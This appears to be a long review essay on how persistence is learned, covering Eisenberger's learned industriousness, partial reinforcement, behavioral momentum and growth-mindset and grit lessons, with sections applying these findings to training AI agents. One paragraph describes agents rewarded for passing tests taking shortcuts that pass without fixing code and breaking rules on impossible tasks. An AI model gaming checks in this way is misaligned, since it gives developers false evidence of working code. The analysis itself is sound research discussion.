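Researchers can test whether persistence taught on one activity spreads to another by rewarding one group for hard work and another for easy work, then giving both groups a different task. Eisenberger's *Learned Industriousness* (1992) reviewed more than two decades of such experiments on rats, children and adults, many of them his own, and proposed a theory to explain the results. By industriousness he meant a general readiness to exert effort, which overlaps with tenacity but also covers working fast, forcefully or carefully for a short time.

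### How effort could become rewarding

The theory starts from the law of least effort, which the psychologist Clark Hull stated in 1943. An animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the easier one. Rats prefer the shorter of two runways and the lighter of two levers. People tend to avoid mental work too, and Kukkonen et al. (2025) describe the unpleasantness of mental effort as a robust finding.

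Eisenberger then assumed that effort produces a sensation that is similar across tasks. He thought pushing a heavy lever and doing hard arithmetic felt alike enough, though not identical, for learning about one to affect the other.

Through ordinary conditioning, a rat will eventually work to hear a sound that regularly comes just before food. Psychologists call the sound a secondary reward because it gets its value from the food. Eisenberger proposed that the sensation of effort gains value in the same way when reward follows hard work, which makes effort less unpleasant. Reward for easy work has the opposite effect. Because different tasks produce a similar sensation, the change also affects tasks that the animal has never been rewarded for.

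Suppose a child can have a small prize worth 4 without working, or a large prize worth 10 for copying out a dull page. If the copying feels as bad as losing 8, the large prize is worth only 2 to her, and she takes the small one. If earlier rewards for hard work have cut that unpleasantness to 5, the large prize is worth 5, and she does the copying. She would still choose an easier way to earn the large prize. The theory therefore predicts that people will accept more labor for the same gain, not that they will seek out pointless labor. Someone who finds each attempt less unpleasant will also make more attempts before giving up, including on tasks that turn out to be hopeless.

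Older theories of conditioning explain well why a rat that gets food only after 15 presses learns to press many times, and why it may keep pressing long after the food stops. Eisenberger did not dispute them, but they dealt mainly with one behavior at a time. He wanted to explain why a rat that had worked hard at a lever would also work harder in a runway.

### Rats that worked harder elsewhere

In 1967, Wenrich and colleagues gave some rats food for every trip down a runway and others food for every fifteenth trip. They then taught all the rats to press a lever, rewarding every press, and finally stopped the food. The rats that had made 15 trips for each reward pressed more after the food stopped, although both groups had the same history with the lever. Another team found that the effect also transfers from lever to runway.

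These rats might have learned only that many responses come before food. To test this, Eisenberger and his colleagues varied how hard rats had to press the lever. Presses that were too weak earned nothing, so high-force rats would have made more presses per pellet. The researchers corrected for this by pairing each high-force rat with a low-force rat and adding the failed presses to the number its partner had to make. When they later put the rats in a runway that no longer gave food, the high-force group made many more round trips than the low-force group.

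The amount of training also mattered. Some rats ate from a hopper, gnawing their food through wire mesh, while others ate from the cage floor. After 27 days of this feeding, the hopper-fed rats ran more than the others in a runway in a different room once food there had stopped, but after 9 days they did not.

The table lists three more experiments from Eisenberger's review. In each, one group had to do several times as much work as another for the same reward.

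| Subjects | Reward in the harder condition | Second task | How long the effect showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Food after five round trips, not one | Choosing a stiff lever worth two pellets over a light one worth one | All 12 test sessions |
| Hospital patients with depression | Approval after four or five chores, not one | Sorting data cards | Four sessions, weakening but still above the other groups |
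| Children with learning disabilities | A reward after four or five words learned, not one | Mathematics test and handwriting | During a 50-minute test and a handwriting assignment |

The tasks used to test transfer look quite different from those on which effort was first rewarded. However, Eisenberger's review gives few sample sizes, and most of the experiments came from his own laboratory, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

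### Effort, variety and self-control in people

People who solve hard problems also fail more often, so failure rather than effort may make them persistent. To separate the two, Eisenberger and Leonard (1980) had one group of students work on complex anagrams and matched each student in another group with one of them. The matched student got an easy anagram whenever the partner had solved one and an impossible anagram whenever the partner had failed. Both therefore had the same sequence of successes and failures, but the matched student's successes took little effort. All the students then worked on unsolvable visual puzzles, and those who had solved complex anagrams persisted longer.

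Another experiment tested whether varied training transfers better to a new task. Female students practiced anagrams, mathematics problems, visual comparisons, or a mixture of all three, with the same total number of trials in each group. They then wrote a short essay. The mixed group wrote the longest essays and the best ones for their length. Eisenberger had predicted this because he thought effort becomes rewarding partly in relation to its setting, so practice in more settings should carry over to more new situations. The experiment supports his prediction, but it used only one later task and does not show how fast the benefit grows with variety.

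In *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control*, Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson (1985) studied second- and third-grade children. They repeatedly gave the children a choice between copying nonsense words for a large payment and getting a small payment without working. Over the next several days, some children earned money for high performance at counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes, others earned it for low performance, and a third group did none of these tasks. When the children faced the original choice again, only those paid for high performance chose the copying more often than before.

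This result is hard to explain as a gain in confidence or knowledge, because every child had already done the copying successfully and knew the reward for it. The most natural explanation is that they minded the work less.

The effect was limited to the kind of demand children and students had been trained to meet, and it was stronger when something in the new situation recalled the earlier training. Children who earned points for reading accurately went on to make more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading quickly made up stories faster. Training children to wait for a reward made them more willing to wait but had no measurable effect on their willingness to work, and training them to work didn't make them more willing to wait. Students wrote longer and better essays when the person assigning the essay had earlier demanded a lot of them than when that person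 had demanded little.

How children described their training also affected how much it carried over to other tasks. Eisenberger taught some children to say to themselves that trying hard helped them remember pictures, and others to say that it helped with all their school work. The second group later chose the harder, better-paid writing task more often.

### Whether effort training reduces cheating

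Someone who minds hard work less should be less tempted by a dishonest shortcut. Eisenberger and Masterson tested this in 1983 with students who had solved hard problems, easy problems or none. The students then tried anagrams that were almost impossible to solve in the time allowed. After each one, they saw the answer and marked whether they had found it themselves, so they could cheat by falsely marking that they had. Most students cheated, but those who had solved hard problems cheated less.

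Eisenberger and Shank (1985) repeated the test with a different way of cheating, and also measured how much students valued hard work. They used anagrams of words that students in earlier tests had not known, and timed how long each student worked before cheating. Among students with no training, those with a strong work ethic lasted almost twice as long as those with a weak one. Training on hard problems made students with a weak work ethic last substantially longer. It made no reliable difference to the others, who already held out for a long time.

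Another explanation is that students who had just struggled with hard problems found it less embarrassing to admit failure. That could account for the difference between the hard and easy groups, but it explains less well why students with no training also cheated more than the hard group in the 1983 experiment. The 1985 experiment measured time before cheating, so a higher score could mean that a student cheated later, not that the student didn't cheat.

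### Modern tests

Eisenberger's subjects generally earned rewards by succeeding at something demanding, so effort and success came together. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), tried to reward effort itself. In their laboratory experiment, 121 people watched a sequence of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the letter one, two or three places earlier. They completed 15 blocks in about 15 minutes and got between 1 and 60 cents after each.

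One group's payments depended on the difficulty of the block and on how hard the person's heart was working, which the researchers measured from the delay between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the ejection of blood. The other group's payments were random. Accuracy hardly mattered, since a block qualified for payment if at least half the answers were correct, and nearly all blocks did. Payment in the first group depended much more on difficulty than on exertion, because an easy block paid 1 to 5 cents and a hard one 40 to 60, and the heart measurements only set the amount within each range.

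Everyone then did 50 addition problems, choosing the difficulty from five levels. The researchers told them they would get no more money and no feedback. Those who had been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 in the other group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but not quite without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

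Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online with five samples, 1,457 people in all, this time paying according to difficulty alone. Only one of the first four samples gave a significant result. The fifth, with 500 people, gave a clear one, and the five together gave an effect size of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). The average person in the trained group therefore chose a level at least as hard as those chosen by about 59% of the untrained group. This is a small effect, though the training took only about 12 minutes. It lasted through the roughly 20 minutes of addition problems that came straight after the training, but the experiments did not test whether it lasted until the following day.

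The addition problems were fairly similar to the training, since both were short mental tasks on a screen with numbered levels of difficulty. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people may have carried over a brief habit of associating difficulty with money rather than learning to value effort. Choosing harder problems also doesn't show that people would continue after failure, since someone can prefer difficult sums and still give up at once on a problem she can't solve.

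Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht (2024), in *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort*, separated effort from success more directly by paying some people for choosing harder levels of a task and others for performing well. They found limited evidence that paying for hard choices made people keep choosing harder levels after payment ended, and mixed evidence that the preference spread to an unrelated task.

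Other studies of effort are also mixed. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* reports no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, in brain activity measured during exertion, or in voluntary effort on another task. This is weaker evidence against Eisenberger than it appears, because his theory requires reward to follow effort, and exercise may not bring much reward. *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats* reports that exercise did increase industriousness in rats. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who got rewarding feedback as they completed parts of a task found their effort more rewarding but did not report exerting more.

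### What reward teaches an agent

Developers usually reward agents for success. Song and colleagues, for instance, weighted each of four attempts to fix a bug by its test result minus the average result of the other three. Suppose two attempts are long and two are short. If only the long ones succeed, each long attempt gets a weight of +2/3 and each short one −2/3, so training encourages working longer. If only the short ones succeed, the signs reverse and training encourages stopping sooner. Rewarding success therefore encourages persistence only where persistence led to success in the training tasks.

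Clay and colleagues explain people's usual dislike of effort in a similar way. People fail more often at hard tasks, so those rewarded only for success learn to associate effort with failure. Rewarding an agent for the length or difficulty of its attempts would avoid this, but the agent could then earn reward by wasting steps.

Easy successes should also affect agents and people differently. In Eisenberger's theory, reward for easy work makes people less industrious. Under the scheme that Song and colleagues used, every attempt at a task the agent always solves gets a weight of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. The early quitting in *Back to Basics* is not a counterexample, since it disappeared when training omitted the final "done" step. This suggests that the agent had learned a habit of issuing that action rather than a dislike of effort.

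Eisenberger's explanation depends on an unpleasant sensation that has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Another explanation, which Eisenberger credits to the psychologist Howard Rachlin, may suit agents better because it doesn't require feeling anything. An animal that has to respond many times for each reward could learn a general rule that sustained activity brings rewards. Eisenberger thought this could contribute to his results but could not explain all of them, since requiring more force also had an effect when the number of presses was the same. How far such a rule spread in an agent would depend on the conditions attached to it. A rule such as "keep editing until the tests pass" would apply to most programming but not to a web search, which has no tests.

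The cheating experiments apply even less easily to AI agents. Eisenberger's students had to solve the hard problems during training, so dishonesty never earned them anything. An agent rewarded whenever the tests pass gets the same reward for a shortcut that passes them without fixing the code as for an honest repair. Unless developers catch such shortcuts, training on hard tasks could make them more likely, which may help explain why some agents break rules when a task is impossible.

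Eisenberger's results on variety suggest that agents trained on many kinds of task should carry persistence further than agents trained on one. It is less clear whether actual training is varied in the relevant sense. The tasks in *SWE-Master* came from different code bases, but all were repairs that the agent made by editing files and checked with tests. They have far more in common than anagrams, arithmetic and comparing pictures do. By Eisenberger's reasoning, persistence learned this way should spread readily to unfamiliar code bases and much less to research or office work. Companies that train general-purpose agents may use a much broader mixture of tasks, but they publish too little to say how broad.

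Researchers could test the prediction with a version of the essay experiment. They would train one copy of a model only on software repair and another on a mixture of repair, web research and spreadsheet work, with the same total number of attempts. Both copies would then face a kind of task new to both, with the same instructions and budget. Some of these tasks should be impossible, with clear evidence of this available partway through, because an agent that works longer on solvable tasks may have become better at them rather than more persistent.

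## Partial reinforcement, extinction and behavioral momentum

Eisenberger varied how hard his subjects had to work for a reward, whereas earlier researchers varied how often they rewarded work and then stopped rewarding it. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and once it presses at a steady rate, the researchers cut off the food. The rat keeps pressing for a while and then slows down. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and they usually measure an animal's persistence by how slowly it happens.

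Researchers can measure resistance to extinction by the response rate that remains or by the percentage of the original rate that remains, and the two measures sometimes disagree. Suppose one rat slows from 60 presses a minute to 12 after five sessions without food, and another slows from 20 to 8. The first rat still presses more, but it has kept only 20% of its original rate, while the second has kept 40%.

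### Why unreliable rewards make behavior last

In 1939, Lloyd Humphreys conditioned people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. One group felt the puff after every light and another after a random half of the lights. When the puffs ended, the second group kept blinking at the light for longer. This was surprising because psychologists generally assumed that each pairing strengthened a habit and each omission weakened it.

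Other researchers found the same pattern with rewards. In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, once rewards stop, behavior that was rewarded only some of the time lasts longer than behavior that was rewarded every time. In a doctoral thesis, Hilton (1967) described the effect as easy to replicate when animals work for a reward, but extremely difficult to show when they only learn that one event signals another, as Humphreys' volunteers had.

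The simplest explanation is that animals and people used to irregular rewards take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. Suppose an animal gives up once its run of failures would have had less than a 5% chance under the old schedule. If every response used to earn a reward, one failure is enough. If half did, it takes five failures, and if one in ten did, it takes 29. Humphreys found evidence for this explanation when he asked people to guess whether a second light would follow a first. When the second light stopped coming, those who had always seen it soon stopped predicting it, while those who had seen it half the time took much longer.

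But noticing the change to no reward can't be the whole explanation. In separate 1962 experiments, John Theios and Herbert Jenkins rewarded animals irregularly, then rewarded every response for a period before extinction began. The change should then have been as obvious to these animals as to animals that had always been rewarded, yet the irregularly rewarded animals persisted longer.

A newer version of the idea can partly answer this objection. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes a computer model in which a learner infers which of several hidden states its surroundings are in, and extinction depends on how fast that belief changes. An animal that once experienced irregular rewards might take a run of failures as a return to that earlier state rather than the end of food.

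Abram Amsel explained the effect through frustration, which an animal feels when it expects food and finds none. The animal then starts to feel some of this frustration in advance, which at first makes it hold back. On a partial schedule, however, it sometimes responds despite the feeling and gets food, so the feeling gradually becomes a signal to go on. An animal that has always found food first meets frustration in extinction, so it has never learned to continue despite it.

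*Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews a century of research on disappointed expectations and describes evidence that emotion is involved in persistence. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, eliminated the partial reinforcement effect in rats running down a runway. Other researchers identified dopamine neurons that became more active when an expected reward did not arrive. When the researchers stimulated the connections from these neurons at those moments, rats kept pursuing a reward after it had stopped coming.

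E. J. Capaldi explained the effect through memory instead. In his theory, a rat starts each trial remembering how the last one ended. If it runs while remembering a failure and then finds food, it learns to run after failures. The order of rewards therefore matters as well as their number. Suppose one rat alternates between failure and success, while another repeats a cycle of three failures and three successes. Both find food half the time, but only the second learns that it can find food after three failures in a row, so Capaldi's theory predicts that it will keep running longer in extinction.

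*Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, applies this kind of explanation to trials seconds or minutes apart, when traces of the last reward are still fresh. For trials a day apart, the theory must assume that memories of failure last overnight or are revived by the start of the next trial. Amsel and Capaldi agree that persistent animals have learned to respond after failure, whereas the noticing theory holds that they haven't yet detected the change. The difference between Amsel and Capaldi also matters for language models, because only Amsel's theory requires a feeling.

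### Momentum and the rate of reward

John Nevin's theory of behavioral momentum compares behavior to a moving object, which has a speed and a mass. The speed is the rate at which an animal responds, which depends on how reliably responding brings reward. The mass is the behavior's resistance to disruption, which depends on how much reward the animal receives in that setting, whether or not the behavior earned it.

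Nevin and his colleagues tested this idea with pigeons in 1990 (Podlesnik and DeLeon, 2015, *Behavioral Momentum Theory*). The birds pecked a key that was sometimes red and sometimes green. Pecking earned about 60 food deliveries an hour under either color, but the researchers added free food when the key was red, which made the total about five times as high. The pigeons pecked more slowly when the key was red. But when the researchers stopped all food, pecking on the red key fell by a smaller proportion over seven sessions than pecking on the green key. The result was similar when the researchers instead fed the birds before a session.

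In a second experiment, pecking the right-hand key earned 15 deliveries an hour under two colors. Under one of those colors, the birds could also earn 45 an hour by pecking the left-hand key. This slowed their pecking on the right-hand key but made it harder to disrupt. It was about as persistent as when the right-hand key provided all 60 deliveries. Researchers have found similar effects in goldfish, rats and people.

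The theory's equation for extinction is:

log(Bₜ / B₀) = −t(c + dr) / rᵇ

The logarithm is to base 10.

- B₀ is the response rate before extinction, and Bₜ is the rate after t sessions without reward.
- r is the number of rewards per hour in the setting before extinction.
- c is the disruption caused by ending the link between response and reward.
- d is the disruption caused by the change in the situation, for each reward per hour that disappears.
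- b describes how strongly past reward protects the behavior.

Researchers usually estimate b at about 0.5, so protection grows with the square root of the reward rate. With c = 1 and d = 0.001, after a lean schedule of 10 rewards an hour, the logarithm falls by 1.01 / 3.16, or 0.32, per extinction session. After five sessions it is −1.6, so the animal responds at about 3% of its original rate. After a rich schedule of 100 rewards an hour, the logarithm falls by only 1.1 / 10, or 0.11, per session, and after five sessions the animal still responds at about 28% of its original rate.

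Behavior persists much more under the rich schedule, which seems to contradict the partial reinforcement effect. Nevin and his colleagues reconciled the two through d. Taking away frequent food changes an animal's situation more abruptly than taking away rare food, and so disrupts its behavior more. At very high rates of reward, this disruption outweighs the extra protection that frequent food provides. The table applies the same equation to pigeons that all peck once a second when they are not eating.

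| Pecks per food delivery | Deliveries per hour | Share of original rate after 5 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 41% |
| 6 | 600 | 47% |
| 36 | 100 | 28% |
| 360 | 10 | 3% |

With these values, a bird that got food for every sixth peck outlasts one that got it for every peck, as the partial reinforcement effect predicts, but a bird that got food for every 36th peck does not. Persistence is greatest at 1,000 food deliveries an hour (c divided by d), and partial reward produces more persistence than continuous reward only if food comes at least about once every 13 pecks. Other values of d would move these points, so the reconciliation allows both results but does not explain why partial reinforcement works on much leaner schedules. Nevin also argued that some demonstrations of the effect counted total responses, and that the richer schedule could look more persistent if researchers instead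 measured how steeply responding fell from its starting rate.

Feeding the animals before a session allows a cleaner test because it reduces their appetite without removing the food from the experiment, so the term with d does not apply. The theory then predicts that behavior will always be more persistent in the richer setting, which agrees with the 1990 results.

### Relapse and the case against momentum theory

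Extinction doesn't erase what an animal has learned. Podlesnik and Shahan (2009), in *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, had pigeons peck under two signals, one of which came with extra free food. The extra food made pecking slower but more resistant to extinction, and it led to more relapse in three tests. One was resurgence, in which an old behavior returns after researchers stop rewarding the behavior that replaced it.

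Resurgence became a problem for the theory. In the theory's extended equation, rewards for the new behavior suppress the old behavior while they last, but they also add to the reward in the setting and so strengthen the old behavior in the long run. Andrew Craig and Timothy Shahan tested the equation in 2016 with rats that had pressed a lever for food delivered at either a high or a low rate. Among rats that received no food for a new behavior, pressing was less persistent after the high rate, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pressing returned only in rats whose new behavior had earned food at a high rate, and those rats pressed no more than rats whose new behavior had earned it at a low rate.

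In *Resurgence as Choice* (2016), Shahan and Craig proposed that an animal continually chooses between behaviors according to what each has been worth, so an old behavior returns when its replacement loses value. Their account doesn't need anything like the mass in momentum theory. Ringdahl and O'Brien conclude in *Behavioral Momentum Theory* that the theory explains persistence well under certain conditions but has weaknesses that have led researchers to develop new models.

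One of those conditions seems to be the experimental design. In Nevin's experiments, the same animal switched between a richer and a leaner setting, each with its own signal. Craig and Shahan gave each rat only one rate of reward and compared separate groups. Richer schedules usually produce more persistence in the first design and often produce less in the second.

### When one animal learns both schedules

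The partial reinforcement effect changes in a similar way. It is reliable when separate groups learn the two schedules, but it can shrink or reverse when one animal learns both. Amsel, Michael Rashotte and a colleague reported in 1966 that rats rewarded every time in one runway and only sometimes in another became persistent in both. The effect disappeared because persistence spread to the runway where food had always come.

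Frode Svartdal found a full reversal with schedules that rewarded 80% and 40% of responses. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory*, he suggested that each schedule pulls persistence on the other toward its own level. Suppose people trained on only the 80% schedule make 100 responses in extinction and those trained on only the 40% schedule make 200. If training on both moved each figure 30 toward the other, the totals would be 130 and 170, and the ordinary effect would shrink. If it moved each by 70, they would be 170 and 130, and the effect would reverse. The same paper reproduces Svartdal's pattern in simulations but notes that his idea can't explain a result by Kruse and Overmier.

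These results complicate any test of whether trained persistence spreads. If a researcher trains one agent on both easy and hard kinds of task and finds it equally persistent on each, the training may have made no difference, or persistence may have spread from the hard tasks to the easy ones. To tell which, the researcher would need to train separate copies of the agent, each on one kind of task.

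### Persistence carried to a new situation

Amsel's theory predicts that persistence should spread widely. An animal that has learned to keep going through frustration in one situation should also keep going in others where frustration feels similar. Amsel thought that the mixture of rewards and disappointments in an animal's early life shapes "the general, longterm temperamental characteristics of individuals", including whether they persist or give up.

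McCuller, Wong and Amsel (1976), in *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction*, tested the prediction across two different activities. In their first experiment, ten rats learned to press a bar, at first 10 times per food pellet and eventually 100. Ten others spent the same time in a similar box without a bar. Every rat also learned to run down a runway that always had food at the end. The researchers then removed the food and gave each rat one run a day for 24 days. The rats trained on the bar ran faster throughout, but the difference was not reliable in the last stretch before the goal.

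The second experiment used 44 rats in four groups, which worked up to 10, 40, 80 or 120 presses per pellet. The more presses a group had made for each pellet, the more slowly its running declined over 32 days without food rewards. The difference was statistically significant for how quickly rats left the start box and for their overall speed, but not for the later segments of the runway taken separately. After two months without training, rats trained with more presses per pellet still left the start box faster in extinction.

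However, McCuller and colleagues weren't sure what had spread. If frustration brought back whatever a rat had done when frustrated before, the rats should have made pressing movements in the runway, much as rats in earlier experiments had repeated old rituals. Instead, they ran. The rats may have learned to keep checking an empty food cup, but then the effect should have been strongest near the goal, and it was clearest at the start of the runway. The researchers also pointed out that the same experimenter had lifted the rats from their cages before both activities. The rats may have associated that handling with persistent work, which would explain why the effect was clearest at the start. If so, persistence might not have spread without that shared cue.

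Other evidence points to broader transfer. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats used to very sweet water were suddenly given much weaker sweet water. Rats that stayed with the weaker water until they drank normally again were later undisturbed by a smaller food reward in a runway, unlike rats that had experienced the change only once. Ross (1964) found that persistence carried over even when the apparatus, the movement and the animal's need all changed.

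Green and colleagues overstate the case when they write that learning to persist through frustration in one situation "seems to guarantee" transfer to others. In two experiments reported in 1971, Rashotte failed to confirm the earlier result of Wenrich and colleagues that irregular reward in a runway makes rats persist at a lever. McCuller and colleagues suspected that rats make so many unrewarded approaches to the food cup while learning to press a lever that they all become persistent, whatever their earlier training. That is plausible, but it also implies that a little irregular reward during ordinary training can outweigh the effects of earlier training.

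*Durability and Generalizability of Persistence Training*, by Jack Nation, John Cooney and Kevin Gartrell (1979), reports the best-known attempt to train people in this way. Nation's group thought that people who give up easily might gain more from a mixture of success and failure than from constant success, because failure would no longer be a reason to stop. Students who had the mixed training persisted longer once success was impossible, and the effect outlasted the training session and carried over to a different task. Because the tasks were brief laboratory exercises, the study is better evidence on whether persistence can spread than on how far it spreads in everyday life.

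### Lean schedules for agents

A rat begins each trial with some trace of the earlier ones, but an agent normally begins each attempt with no record of previous attempts. Those attempts affect it only by changing its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. So an agent that solves one in ten of its training tasks differs from a rat on a lean reinforcement schedule, because it cannot learn to persist through a string of failures it does not remember.

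In Song and colleagues' scheme, the agent learns nothing from a task when all four attempts fail. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this happens about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Rare success does not in itself teach persistence either, because a success that took few steps teaches the agent to work briefly.

A single run is a closer parallel to the lean schedule. An agent may edit a file and run the tests many times before it earns its one reward, much as McCuller's rats pressed up to 120 times for a pellet. Capaldi's theory fits this case well because the earlier failures are still in the text the model reads before each action. If a run succeeds after six failed tests, training makes the agent more likely to continue after six failures in later runs. This suggests that an agent should persist through about as many failures as its successful training runs contained, and that its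 persistence beyond that point is less predictable.

Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on tasks with the same success rate. One copy's tasks would usually need one or two repairs, and the other's would need ten. Both copies would then work on impossible tasks with the same instructions and budget. To test for spread, the developers would need to change the software and the form of the error messages as well as the subject. Otherwise, a cue shared with training could produce the effect, as the experimenter's handling may have done with the rats.

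Nevin's theory has no clear parallel in this kind of training. Free reward would mean adding a fixed bonus to every attempt, and because Song and colleagues scored attempts against one another, the bonus would cancel out. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a paper on therapy for autism, describes a related effect in models of animal learning, where free rewards raise the value of the setting, so the animal learns less from each reward it earns. These models alone don't predict that the behavior becomes harder to disrupt.

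Extinction also differs. A rat slows down in extinction because it is still learning. If developers kept training Song's agent on tasks that had become impossible, it would learn nothing and persist exactly as before. If the training method instead compared each attempt with the agent's past average, failures would at first count against whatever the agent had done, so its behavior would change until the average fell to zero.

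Developers normally leave an agent's weights fixed after release, and the agent no longer receives rewards. If it gets the same hopeless task a thousand times, with no notes from earlier runs, it is as likely to persist the last time as the first. Within one run it may still give up as its record of failures grows, but it does so by applying what it learned in training, without unlearning anything. The number of steps before it stops is therefore more a measure of how it interprets failure than an extinction curve.

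## Growth mindset and grit lessons in schools

Nation's students learned to persist by working through a mix of successes and failures. Schools more often take the cheaper approach of telling students what failure means. Most of these lessons teach a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intellectual abilities. A student with a fixed mindset believes the opposite, and may take a bad mark as proof that she isn't clever enough to continue. If she instead sees it as a sign that she needs more practice or a better method, she has a reason to try again. Because the belief is about intelligence in general, changing it should make her persist in French as well as in algebra.

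### Retraining children who gave up

The idea grew out of an experiment that the psychologist Carol Dweck published in 1975, with 12 children aged 8 to 13 who reacted very badly to failure. Over several weeks, half practiced only on arithmetic problems they could solve. The others also failed now and then, and each time the experimenter told them they should have tried harder. Afterwards, the children who had only succeeded still did much worse when they failed, while the others did as well as before or better. The others also blamed failure more on lack of effort. Psychologists call such an explanation for success or failure an attribution, and Dweck (2017) calls the 1970s the "attribution era" of her research.

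The experiment included only twelve children. The retrained children had practiced carrying on after failure, much like rats on a partial reinforcement schedule, and that practice alone could have made them persistent, whatever the experimenter said. Dweck would have needed a third group that failed equally often but heard nothing about effort to separate the effects of the practice and the message. She also tested the children on the same kind of problem they had practiced, so the result shows near transfer at most.

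Later lessons in growth mindset mostly dropped the practice and kept the explanation. They therefore test more directly whether a belief can produce persistence.

### A short lesson in 65 American high schools

The largest careful test is *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019), which studied 12,490 ninth-graders, aged 14 or 15. A research company drew a random sample of American public schools, and 65 of them took part and supplied grades. Software assigned each student to a growth mindset lesson or a lesson about how the brain works. Each lesson had two online sessions of about 25 minutes, roughly 20 days apart.

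The growth mindset lesson compared the brain to a muscle that gets stronger with hard use. Students read stories from older students and wrote advice for a future ninth-grader who was struggling. The lesson described effort, new strategies and asking for help as ways for students to develop their abilities, without telling them outright to work hard.

Yeager and colleagues planned in advance to focus on students whose grades were below average for their school. At the end of the second session, those who took the lesson agreed less than those who didn't with statements that people's intelligence is set and that they can do little about it. The effect size was 0.33, so the average student who took the lesson had a less fixed mindset than about 63% of those who didn't. By the end of the year, their grades in the main subjects were 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale. That is an effect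 size of 0.11, which puts the average student who took the lesson ahead of about 54% of those who didn't. The share with a D or F average (below 2.0) fell from 46% to 41%.

An effect of 0.11 is small, but few programs in real schools have much larger effects. Yeager and colleagues note that the median effect in a set of federally funded trials in American secondary schools was 0.03, and those programs cost thousands of dollars per student.

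The lesson changed stated beliefs by about the same amount in every school, but its effect on grades varied. It raised grades more in schools where students who had not taken it, when offered a choice, tended to pick challenging mathematics problems they could learn from over easy ones. Among schools with low or medium achievement, the gain was 0.18 points in the quarter where students chose challenging problems most often. Yeager and colleagues suggest that students elsewhere may have faced disapproval from their peers for seeking out hard work. They did not assign students to schools, so other differences between the schools could be responsible.

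Nobody timed how long these students kept at a hard problem. The closest evidence is that, in 41 schools, 36% of students who had taken the lesson enrolled in advanced mathematics the following year, compared with 33% of the others. The researchers had not preregistered that analysis, and choosing a hard course is different from staying with it after failing a test.

### Two meta-analyses in one journal issue

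In 2023, *Psychological Bulletin* printed two meta-analyses of growth mindset lessons in the same issue, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* (Macnamara and Burgoyne, 2022), which had appeared online the year before, combined 63 studies of 97,672 students and found an average effect on achievement of 0.05. The effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues, 2022) examined 53 samples and found an average effect of 0.14.

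Part of the gap exists because the two teams reported results for different groups of students. Burnette and colleagues' 0.14 is for the groups they expected to benefit most, such as students at risk of failing, while 0.05 is an average over everyone. If a lesson had an effect of 0.14 on the struggling half of a school and none on the rest, the average effect would be 0.07, which is within Macnamara and Burgoyne's confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.09.

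But the two teams also disagreed about the quality of the evidence. Macnamara and Burgoyne graded the studies on design and reporting and found smaller effects in the better ones. In the six best studies, with 13,571 students, the effect was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.10). Effects were larger in papers whose authors stood to gain financially from positive results. Macnamara and Burgoyne looked for groups of students who benefited more and found no meaningful differences, which counts against the idea that targeting explains the whole gap.

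One of their analyses covered 13 studies, with 18,355 students, in which the lesson had demonstrably changed students' mindsets as intended. The effect on achievement in those studies was 0.04, no larger than the overall average and not significantly different from zero. If the lessons raised achievement by changing mindsets, these studies should have shown the largest gains.

Burnette and colleagues, who paid more attention to variation, estimated that a new lesson for a group likely to benefit would have an effect between −0.08 and 0.35. A school that adopts one could see a worthwhile gain or no gain.

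In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should ask where effects occur instead of whether there is an average effect. They reanalyzed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data with Burnette's approach and reported positive effects. Yeager co-wrote the commentary. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) replied that the reanalysis had also changed effect sizes, how subgroups were coded and which studies were included, often without explanation. If so, the positive result cannot be attributed to Burnette's approach alone.

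A separate review, Gazmuri's *Can growth mindset interventions improve academic achievement?* (2023), covered 24 randomized trials with school-age children. The effects were absent or very small, according to EducationHQ's *Growth mindset interventions have null or very modest impact on student outcomes*. This evidence gives little reason to expect that a short lesson will change the average student's achievement. A small benefit for struggling students remains plausible, mainly because the national study selected its schools at random and registered its main analyses in advance.

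### Twelve weeks of grit lessons in Istanbul

The best evidence that schools can teach persistence comes from a longer program in Turkey, which Alan, Boneva and Ertac (2019) evaluated in *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better*. The students were fourth-graders, most of them 8 to 10 years old. According to J-PAL's *How Malleable are Non-Cognitive Skills?*, the researchers randomly assigned whole schools, 36 with about 1,700 students in one sample and 16 with about 1,300 in another. Teachers in 23 of the 52 schools learned to deliver the program and to praise effort in their ordinary lessons. For about twelve weeks, they spent about two hours a week on videos, case studies and activities about effort, setting goals and learning from failure.

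The researchers had the children play a game for prizes instead of relying on questionnaires. In each of five rounds, a child had about a minute and a half to find three pairs of numbers in a grid, with each pair adding up to 100. Before each round, the children could usually choose between an easy grid worth one prize and a hard grid worth four. Almost everyone could solve the easy grid, but only about a quarter solved the hard one.

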